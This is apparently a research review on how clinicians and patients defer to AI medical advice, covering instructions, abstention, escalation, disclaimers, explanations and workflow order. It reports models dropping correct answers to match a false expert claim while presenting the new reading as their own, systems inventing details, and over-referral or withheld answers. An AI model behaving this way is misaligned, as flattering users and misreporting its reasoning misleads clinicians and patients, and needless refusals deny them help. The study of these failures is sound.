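The explanations are the most worrying part if a clinician is meant to check them, because a clinician who saw only the final explanation would have no sign that the model had changed its answer. Opus 5 first described a normally curved diaphragm on one image. After the radiologist's false claim, it said the same diaphragm had lost its curve and presented this as its own reading of the image. According to the LLM that graded the explanations, the models almost never mentioned a disagreement when they abandoned a right answer.

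### What system instructions can add

Instructions are the easiest remedy to try, and several small experiments suggest that they help. Roy and colleagues told the models to verify automated findings against the image. Haiku 4.5 then abandoned 50% of its correct answers when the tool gave false findings, down from 83%, and two other models also improved. None of these improvements was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They tested the instruction only with the tool, so nobody knows whether it would help against the radiologist's claim, which misled the stronger models far more.

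An instruction can also describe how to reason. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave LLMs 60 patient cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. One version of the prompt told the model to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon somebody must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of urgency in 90.0% of cases with this version, the best result in the paper, compared with 74.2% to 86.7% without it, depending on the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The team ran this version only once, and the difference between 86.7% and 90.0% is two cases.

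Such an instruction can lead to needless referrals. With it, two Claude models did slightly worse when they used extended reasoning before answering, mostly because they overestimated how urgent symptoms were. Fraile Navarro and colleagues hypothesise that a long instruction to deliberate, combined with long reasoning, may push models towards escalation.

Okumura's own experiment shows how much the wording of a request can matter. He gave four LLMs six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one had caused the other. In one, staff wrote reports faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had changed its workflow at the same time. Half the prompts asked for an academic examination of cause and effect, and half asked for advice to present at a management meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation.

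Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the practical ones. An added sentence then asked the models to reconsider the judgement from the perspective of causal relationships, and the share of practical answers that were cautious rose to between 73% and 100%. The models could evidently give cautious answers, but usually didn't when somebody wanted a recommendation.

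A patient might similarly say that their headaches stopped after they started a supplement and ask what dose to take long term. The study did not test medical questions, but a model that behaved the same way would discuss doses without mentioning that headaches often stop by themselves. Few patients would know to ask it to reconsider, so the developer would have to add that step. However, none of Okumura's scenarios contained good evidence of cause and effect, so the experiment could not show whether the extra sentence would also make models doubt treatments that work. An LLM also did the scoring, although its scores matched Okumura's own blind scores 90% of the time on 50 of the answers.

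### Asking before answering

Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models are more likely than earlier ones to ask follow-up questions and use hedging language. A developer can encourage questions by adding rubric points for them, but the model may then ask questions that earn points whether or not they improve the advice. It is better to score the advice at the end of the conversation and subtract a little for each question. Asking about sudden breathlessness can then raise the score, because the answer could change the advice, while asking about the patient's favourite sport lowers it.

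That method needs someone to answer the model's questions during training, usually an LLM playing the patient. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients are a poor guide to how real people behave. The model may therefore learn to rely on complete, tidy replies that real patients do not give.

### Withholding an answer

Abstention means withholding an answer when the system is too uncertain or lacks information. The developer sets a confidence threshold, and the system withholds any answer that falls below it. The confidence figure can be the one the model states, or the share of repeated attempts at the same question that give the same answer.

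In this invented example, 1,000 people ask about their symptoms and 100 of them need urgent care. Urgent cases are more common among the uncertain answers, because dangerous conditions often resemble harmless ones.

| Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Urgent cases left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 180 | 0 |
| 50% | 950 | 145 | 20 |
| 70% | 800 | 85 | 50 |
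| 90% | 500 | 25 | 80 |

With a 90% threshold, only 5% of the system's answers are wrong, compared with 18% without a threshold, but 80 of the 100 urgent patients get no answer. Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% withholds another 300 answers, of which 60 were wrong and 240 were right. Abstention risks refusing useful help in this way. A report that gave only the error rate among answered questions would hide that loss and make the 90% threshold look safest.

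The same problem arises in training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and withholding an answer earns 0. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − 3(1 − *p*) is above 0, that is, when *p* is above 75%. If withholding an answer from an urgent patient loses 2 points, the threshold for that patient drops to 25%. The model would then give urgent patients diagnoses that are often wrong.

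Both schemes wrongly treat the diagnosis and the next step as a single answer. An adviser can tell a patient that it cannot identify the cause of their chest pain and that they need an examination today. The developer should therefore set a separate threshold for each, so that the system can withhold a diagnosis and still advise the patient to seek care.

A threshold is also no use if the confidence ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence when judging how urgently a patient needed care. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 cases in which a chatbot judged an emergency to be less urgent than it was. Withholding every answer without a high rating would have removed about 73 answers but none of those 23 errors.

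### Escalation and the test of ChatGPT Health

Escalation means directing the user to a clinician or to urgent care. A developer can train for it by rewarding the model for recommending the right level of urgency, or can add a separate program that detects particular symptoms and displays a fixed warning. If training penalizes missed emergencies but not unnecessary visits, the model will learn to send almost everyone to a doctor.

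Soon after OpenAI launched its health feature, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether it escalated cases appropriately. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the team wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties, and that three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the right level of urgency for each. The researchers ran each scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 interactions. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

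ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than physicians did in 52% of emergencies and sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026). Errors in both directions are harder to fix than errors in one, because making the system more cautious overall would reduce missed emergencies but add needless visits. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. A rubric that gave points for mentioning the warning signs would have scored that explanation well.

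The feature was also supposed to show a crisis line number to users at high risk of suicide, but the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to harm themselves.

Medical Economics reports that OpenAI welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how people typically use the product, which is built for conversations where patients answer follow-up questions. OpenAI also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving the model's safety before a wider release.

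Fraile Navarro and colleagues give this reply considerable support. The test's prompts required the model to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now), and did not allow it to ask clarifying questions. The 52% also comes from only four of the 60 scenarios, those where D was the sole acceptable answer. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 recommended care that was not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma.

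The team put the basic version of each scenario to six other LLMs. With the original prompts, 17% of the answers to the four emergencies were not urgent enough. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words, this rose to 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. Every free-text answer that counted as not urgent enough fell in category C, a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to get seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was abnormal or could not be done. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

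So the 52% is a poor estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and changing the format can change the advice as well as its score. ChatGPT Health also answered C in 15 of the 16 versions of one asthma case. The physician who reviewed a sample of the other models' answers thought C was appropriate for that case, so clinicians may disagree about it. The critique doesn't affect the finding about suicide alerts, which doesn't depend on the four emergencies. A better test, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose, would let the system ask questions and give it scripted answers before scoring its final advice.

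### Guardrailed AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrailed version that Google's researchers designed to abstain from all individual advice and leave it to a physician. They built it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google LLM that newer ones have since overtaken.

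The system first takes the patient's history. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart, then summarises what it has learned and invites corrections. A second program, the guardrail, checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. The team added this check to the system's instructions because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits both, then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up.

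Actors played patients by text in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to the AI system, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same ban on giving individual advice. The experienced physicians who reviewed the notes did not know who had taken the history.

| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
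|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message to patient approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

AMIE also covered 64.2% of the listed warning symptoms, more than either group of clinicians. Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing its work than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation.

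The comparison favours the AI, as Vedadi and colleagues partly acknowledge. The clinicians had not been trained to take a history by text without giving their opinion, and physicians in particular are used to giving one. A single evaluator judged whether each consultation contained advice, although three people who made this judgement about earlier conversations had agreed only 80% of the time.

The design depends on the physician's review for safety, but the results for that review are the least reassuring. In 93.3% of scenarios the reviewers' edits did not improve the quality of AMIE's diagnosis, and in 21.7% they made it worse. But reviewers often added tests or more urgent care, and they consistently corrected details the system had made up. The trial contained no planted errors, so it cannot show how often a reviewer would approve a confidently worded note that was wrong.

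The delay before the review is also a problem for the patient with sharp chest pain. The paper's definition of individual advice includes tests, referrals and other interventions suited to the patient, so telling this patient to go to hospital now would seem to break the rule. Several reviewers said the system gave them too little scope to escalate care or contact patients directly. A version for real patients would have to let emergency advice past the guardrail before a physician reads the note.

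## Names, disclaimers and explanations

Developers can present the same advice in very different ways. Framing is everything that shows users what kind of source a system is: its name, stated role, tone, layout and disclaimers. Most studies of framing ask people how much they trust the advice, and few record what people then decide. A change that lowers trust ratings may leave decisions as they were, so rewriting a disclaimer may not reduce deference, although it is far easier than retraining a model.

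### What a name changes

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. They randomly told each participant that the adviser was a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The first two rows of average ratings below cover a question about diet and one about chest discomfort.

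| Rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Should the person take it? (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The human nurse scored higher on every measure, but the AI nurse and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any of them. The researchers had expected people to take the specialised description as a sign of expertise. They suggest that ChatGPT's familiarity may have made up for its lack of a specialised description. No participant saw the two side by side. These results give developers little reason to think that a title such as "AI nurse" raises trust on average, and California's law on professional titles may forbid it anyway.

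The title did matter to participants who were sceptical of medicine, agreeing for example that they understand their health better than most doctors do. The more sceptical participants were, the more competent they thought the AI nurse (a correlation of 0.18), but scepticism made no significant difference to their view of ChatGPT's competence. The correlation is weak and comes from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, a clinical title would appeal most to sceptics, who tend to delay or avoid seeing a doctor, according to research that Landrum and colleagues cite.

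The content of the advice mattered more than its source. Half the participants read advice that fit common sense, and the other half read accurate advice that contradicted it. For chest discomfort, the common-sense advice was to seek emergency care, and the other advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The common-sense advice scored 0.41 points higher on the four-point scale in this scenario, while the largest gap between sources was 0.16. Participants were wary of reassurance about chest pain, whoever gave it. But they were judging on someone else's behalf, and a patient who dreads hospital may more readily believe the advice to rest at home.

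### Lower ratings, same decisions

An earlier study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), also found that people rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed it came from an AI. The 2,280 participants also said they were less willing to follow it. Ratings were still lower when participants were told that a physician had worked with the AI.

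Someone can rate a chatbot's advice below a doctor's and still follow it, because the advice only has to seem good enough, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that people defer to AI. Suppose people score advice out of 100 and follow anything above 50, and an AI label takes 10 points off every score. Someone who would score a doctor's advice at 80 would score the same advice from a chatbot at 70 and still follow it. The label changes the decision only for people who would otherwise have scored the advice between 50 and 60. In Landrum's results, even the AI nurse's advice averaged 3.20 on a scale whose midpoint is 2.5, so most participants probably thought the person should take it. Also, a patient at home at night with no doctor to ask isn't choosing between a doctor and a chatbot.

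*Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study that Shruthi Shekar and colleagues published in NEJM AI. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. But they rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as real doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the harmful advice in them. The AI answers came from GPT-3, a very old model, and each experiment had only 100 participants.

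Lack and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues of how clinical expertise and the stated source of advice affect clinicians' responses to decision support. In the experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians were no better protected from wrong advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI than when it was labelled as coming from a human, so labelling is a weak safeguard.

None of the rating studies with the public can establish how far people rely on AI. Participants risked nothing, mostly judged advice to a stranger, and did not record an answer of their own first, so neither *a* (the share of wrong answers corrected) nor *r* (the share of right answers kept) can be calculated. Landrum and colleagues did not test clearly wrong AI advice. They also removed anyone who could not name the source, so the label was more noticeable to the remaining participants than it would be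 to a hurried user.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded people's decisions, though about general knowledge and not medicine. Participants watched either no video or a five-minute video that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. The companion video made people believe more strongly that LLMs have mental capacities such as intentions. In a second experiment, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from an LLM whose answers were wrong half the time. They agreed with it in 74% to 77% of cases, with no significant difference between the videos.

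The one difference appeared in answers that contradicted themselves, which made up half the total. For example, an answer might state that people can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. People agreed with 62% of these contradictory answers overall, but those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57%. They probably read more critically, and a reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. A reader has no such clue when a chatbot gives a consistent, well-written but wrong account of someone's chest pain. Participants agreed with wrong answers at least as often as with right ones.

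### What a disclaimer can do

The term "disclaimer" often covers two kinds of sentence. "I am not a doctor" describes the source, while "you should see a doctor" is a referral, which recommends an action. Researchers need to count them separately, because a patient may act on a referral without changing their opinion of the chatbot.

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 questions from real patients to four LLMs on one day in July 2025. They scored each of the 908 answers by the strongest statement it contained, on this scale:

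1. No disclaimer or referral
2. A general disclaimer
3. A referral if symptoms persist or get worse
4. An explicit referral
5. An urgent referral

In 97% of the answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional. This is reassuring about referrals, but it doesn't show how many answers admitted the model's limits, because an answer that recommends an appointment scores 4 even if it never mentions those limits.

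Referrals were so common that patients can't have learned much from most of them. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough for the moment. Only 27 of the four models' 908 answers lacked advice to consult a professional, so at least 281 of the 308 answers to these low-urgency questions (91%) included it.

A chatbot that adds "see a doctor" to almost every answer gives patients little information about their own risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of patients have something dangerous, and the chatbot adds this advice to 99% of its answers to them and 95% of its answers to everyone else. A patient who reads it still has only a 5.2% chance of having something dangerous. If the chatbot instead gives an urgent warning to 60% of the patients with something dangerous and 5% of the others, a patient who sees the warning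 has about a 39% chance. The four models made this distinction to some extent, since urgent referrals became more common as the questions became more urgent.

The test took place on a single day, so it cannot show whether disclaimers have become rarer. It also covered only the first reply to each question, whereas Winters alleges that ChatGPT's reminders to consult a professional disappeared as his conversations went on. To measure both kinds of decline, researchers would have to put the same questions to each new model, continue the conversations for many messages, and count statements about the model's limits separately from referrals. The models tested in 2025 already have successors, so the 97% figure may not apply to the products people use now.

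Reis and colleagues did not study what users do after reading a disclaimer. Many people in KFF's poll never followed up with a professional. They may have ignored referrals, but the poll did not record what the chatbots had recommended. The experiment with videos is discouraging because five minutes on how LLMs work is a much more extensive warning than one line under an answer, and it did not change overall agreement.

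A disclaimer that users take seriously may still do harm, because "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to right and wrong answers and may lead users to discount both. In the earlier example of a doctor who is right 80% of the time and a system that is right 90% of the time, suppose a warning raises *r* and lowers *a* by 10 percentage points each. The doctor's accuracy then falls by one point, because cases in which the system could correct the doctor are more than twice as common as cases in which it could mislead them.

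There are still fairly good reasons to include disclaimers. A chatbot that cannot examine anyone ought to make that clear, whether or not users change their behaviour, and adding the sentence takes almost no effort. Disclaimers would be more useful if they appeared selectively. Orson Xu of Columbia University, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, argues that a health AI should sometimes tell users clearly not to rely heavily on a particular answer. Choosing which answers to flag requires more informative confidence ratings than the chatbots gave in the psychiatric triage test.

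### Explanations and lay users

Xu led the largest experiment on explanations described here. In it, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, with and without an AI. Xu, Hu and colleagues released the study as a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), and Nature Medicine published it in August 2026.

The lay people had to decide whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three groups also saw either a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by an LLM.

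| Format | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Across all formats, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, as one would expect if people followed it more often. In the researchers' model, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more with the written explanation than with the bare prediction. This difference was statistically significant but imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3, and each person saw only two wrong predictions.

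A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the written explanation over the bare prediction. In 1,000 decisions with this AI, users given the explanation would get about 40 more right where the AI was right, and about 11 fewer right where it was wrong. If users responded the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would keep its lead in average accuracy until the AI erred in more than about 42% of cases. The bare prediction becomes the better choice if each of the 11 extra errors does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each of the 40 errors avoided. That is quite possible in this task, because most of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles, while accepting the AI's answer when it misses a melanoma could be fatal.

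The explanations were persuasive even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated them for correctness and for how much they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right, people gained more from low-quality written explanations than from low-quality heat maps or similar images. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. Its explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, which was partly true and sounded like a medical reason.

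One model classified the image, and a separate LLM, GPT-4V, then wrote these texts to give reasons for the result. GPT-4V would therefore justify a wrong diagnosis as readily as a right one. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made the tone more confident. A newer model that wrote more cautiously might mislead people less, but it could also produce more convincing reasons for its mistakes.

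### Why the physicians looked steadier

The physicians had a much harder task because they had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each image, with no list to choose from. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with it. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy in any format.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. They argue that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form a belief. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that the 320 medical students who did the same task deferred more than the physicians did.

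But these physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had few right answers that the AI could lead them to abandon. They saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the others, they would have been right without help in only about 44 of them, and only in those 44 could they have given up a right answer. The result is better evidence that their score had little room to fall than that physicians generally resist bad advice. The doctors in Lahore, whose task suited them better, did not hold steady in the same way.

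The study's measure of deference has a related weakness. It counts people as deferential if every answer they got right was one that the AI also got right. A physician with 11.5% accuracy has roughly a 74% chance of missing all of two or three cases unaided, and could therefore count as deferential without ever looking at the AI. The definition thus partly explains why deferential participants did worse on their own. The researchers conclude from this finding that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, which may well be right.

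Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are less affected by this problem. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with the written explanations. Final accuracy was about the same whichever answer came first.

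Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence correlated much more closely with their accuracy when they had these explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or ask a colleague. The explanations raised accuracy less than a prediction alone did, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

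### Should users see the model's reasoning?

Lack and colleagues want developers to stop showing users the reasons a model generates for its answers, and want AI training courses to warn against asking for them. They doubt that the displayed steps match the model's real process, and they point out that many products show only a summary by a smaller model or a status label such as "evaluating".

They also argue that accurate explanations would not solve the problem. A system could describe exactly how it reached a wrong answer, and the user might still accept the answer. In research they cite, some explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In another study, something that looked like an explanation raised trust even when its content was random.

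They would rely on evidence of performance instead of explanations, and they borrow a comparison with medicines from the philosopher Alex London. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients who take them do better. On this view, a doctor should ask how often a system is right about patients like hers and where it tends to fail, which she can't learn from a fluent explanation of one answer.

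Much of this is persuasive, but a doctor cannot tell from a success rate whether the answer in front of her is one of the failures, so she needs something she can check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a radiology study, starts from the idea that explanations can help physicians understand and verify the reasons for a diagnosis. The doctors who used CORA seem to have done this at times by checking the sources it cited.

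Specialists can benefit from explanations too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that such explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. Higher trust alone does not show that explanations help, because Xu's lay participants trusted explanations that misled them.

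The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of explanation. A dermatologist can check "irregular border" against the image, and a doctor can open a cited guideline, but nobody can check a statement like "I considered several causes and ruled out the serious ones." It therefore seems sensible to show clinicians the evidence for an answer and leave out the model's account of how it reached that answer. The drawback is that an expert might occasionally spot a false step in the displayed reasoning. Patients can check much less, so an explanation for them should mostly help them decide what to do next.

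An AI adviser could also explain more than one answer. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, propose showing clinicians two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification, so that they have to choose. The paper describes an experimental design and reports no results. The idea suits cases like the chest-pain patient's, where the second most likely cause is the dangerous one. But it could also lead clinicians to give a far-fetched diagnosis as much weight as a likely one.

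### Two wordings for the chest-pain patient

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the adviser estimates that a strained muscle is most likely and the chance of a clot is 5%. Both of these invented answers express that estimate and recommend assessment today.

The first might read:

> As your AI health expert, I have thought carefully about your symptoms. Pain that sharpens when you breathe in is typical of a strained chest muscle, because those muscles move with every breath. A clot in the lung is much less likely, but you should get assessed today. This is not medical advice.

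The second might read:

> Your symptoms need to be assessed in person today, somewhere that can test for a blood clot in the lung. A strained muscle is the most likely cause, but about 1 in 20 people with symptoms like yours have a clot. This answer comes from a computer program, which cannot examine you or rule out a clot.

The evidence for the changes varies a lot.

| Change in the second wording | What supports it |
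|---|---|
| Puts the action first | The clinical standard for escalation, not an experiment on framing |
| Drops the account of why it is probably a muscle | Xu and colleagues' results with lay people, on skin images only |
| Replaces "AI health expert" with "computer program" | Weak evidence. Landrum and colleagues found that a specialised title made no difference on average, and the machine video helped only with contradictory answers |
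| Gives the chance of a clot as a number | Advice from Xu and colleagues to show uncertainty, which they did not test |
| Says what the program cannot do, instead of "not medical advice" | Honesty about the system's limits. Reis and colleagues did not test users' responses |

Showing a number may not stop users from following wrong advice. Everyone in Xu's experiment saw the AI's confidence, yet wrong predictions lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 points when there was no other explanation. "1 in 20" may work better because it refers to the danger rather than the program's confidence, but some patients will read it as good news.

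A developer can test the two styles directly. The important test uses a wrong answer that reassures the patient and recommends rest, written in each style. Participants would read the case, see one version at random and choose what to do. If 40% still chose to see a doctor after the first version and 50% after the second, the developer would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The right answer needs the same test, because a style that makes people doubt false reassurance might also make them ignore advice to go to hospital.

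## Arranging when and how the advice reaches the user

A doctor who reads the system's answer before she meets the patient with chest pain may ask only the questions it suggests. If she reads the same answer after deciding that the pain is muscular, she may look only for reasons to dismiss it. Whoever installs the system therefore has four choices to make, roughly in this order:

1. Does the user commit to a judgement before seeing the advice?
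2. Does the advice appear for every case, or only when the user asks?
3. Does the system show its doubtful answers, hide them or mark them?
4. What happens when the user and the system disagree?

By default, a consumer chatbot answers only on request, shows everything, doesn't ask users for their own judgement first and leaves them to resolve any disagreement. Other arrangements may work better, but they take time or lead users to ignore correct advice more often.

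### Who goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared giving physicians AI advice before they answered with giving it afterwards. They wrote a long system instruction that made GPT-4 work as a partner in diagnosis. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six vignettes. In one group, 27 physicians read the AI's possible diagnoses and next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first, using the usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise them. The system also compared the physicians' answers with its own and criticised each diagnosis.

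Physicians scored 85% when the AI's advice came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% using the usual sources alone. The 75% comes from the second group's initial answers, so some of that group's gain may be due to a second look at the case. The two orders differed by 3.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it doesn't show that the two orders are equally good.

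Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, when the AI gave its advice first (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary result and needs to be replicated. Earlier research cited in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* also supports giving advice early, since suggestions helped physicians mainly when they had not yet formed a hypothesis.

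Cases also took longer when physicians committed first, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when the AI went first, though the difference could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the average for committing first rose to 723 seconds. If that 92-second gap held in a clinic, a doctor with 20 patients a day would need another half an hour.

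### More deference, similar scores

These results can be reconciled with what Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI about his skin experiment, in which lay people and physicians tended to defer more when they saw the AI's advice first. Deference raises accuracy when the advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong. Everett's team planted no errors, and their AI alone scored higher than the physicians did without it.

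The earlier example shows how the two effects can cancel out. The doctor alone is right in 80% of cases and the system in 90%. Suppose that reading the advice first raises *a* (mistakes corrected) from 70% to 80% and lowers *r* (right answers kept) from 80% to 60%. She now gives up twice as many right answers to wrong advice, but a trial that reported only average accuracy would not show this, because her accuracy rises slightly, from 91.0% to 91.2%.

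With these invented rates, doctors should read the AI's advice first only if it is wrong in fewer than about 11% of cases. If it is wrong in 30%, a doctor who commits to a judgement before reading the advice is right 85.0% of the time, compared with 81.6% for one who reads the advice first. A hospital therefore needs to know the system's error rate on its own patients before choosing an order. Even with a very accurate system, it may still want doctors to commit first if the few errors are dangerous.

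Having the AI give its opinion after the physician only helps if that opinion is independent, and in this trial it often wasn't. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases. When the AI had been given the physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when its list was made without them and checked against a physician's diagnoses for the same vignette. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), quotes the instruction meant to prevent this, which was to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". A physician with a wrong diagnosis may get an apparent second opinion that repeats it.

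A developer can keep the doctor's answer from influencing the model's by sending the model the case alone, saving its answer, and only then sending it the doctor's answer. This delays the doctor by a few seconds at most.

With some systems, doctors have no clear point at which to commit to a judgement before seeing advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. The randomised study also reported a sign of overreliance.

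### On every case or on request

Letting doctors decide when to consult the system does not protect them from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but errors planted in its advice still lowered their scores. And if the system gives advice only on request, doctors who are confident in a wrong judgement will not receive it.

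Suppose the doctor in the example sees 1,000 patients. She asks for advice in 60% of the cases she would get wrong and 30% of those she would get right. Once she has read the advice, *a* is 70% and *r* is 80%. Each answer takes two minutes to read.

| | Advice on every case | Advice on request |
|---|---|---|
| Answers she reads | 1,000 | 360 |
| Mistakes she corrects | 126 | 76 |
| Right answers she abandons | 16 | 5 |
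| Net gain in right answers | 110 | 71 |
| Reading time | 33 hours | 12 hours |

Advice on request gives the doctor about two-thirds of the benefit and takes about a third of the time. But she never asks about 80 of her 200 mistakes, and if those include the missed clots, the time saved isn't worth it. A sensible compromise is to show advice automatically for symptoms that can have a dangerous cause, such as sudden chest pain, and on request for the rest. The system could also check the doctor's plan in the background and interrupt only when it finds a likely error.

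A hospital shouldn't count on users to ask a chatbot to explain or defend its answer, even though they always can. Of the 43 physicians in Everett's trial who answered before the AI, 14 typed nothing beyond the required text, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading the AI's.

### Hiding doubtful advice

When developers use past decisions to simulate a system that hides answers that are probably wrong, they often assume that users who are shown no answer will do as well as they would have without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

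The clinicians treated patients in vignettes based on 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. This condition has three common causes, which can occur together: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). The AI, which was not an LLM, scored each cause from 0 to 100. Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, one group saw all the scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers had chosen to hide.

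The results below cover only the scores that the system hid from one group and showed to the other. Nearly all of these scores were wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
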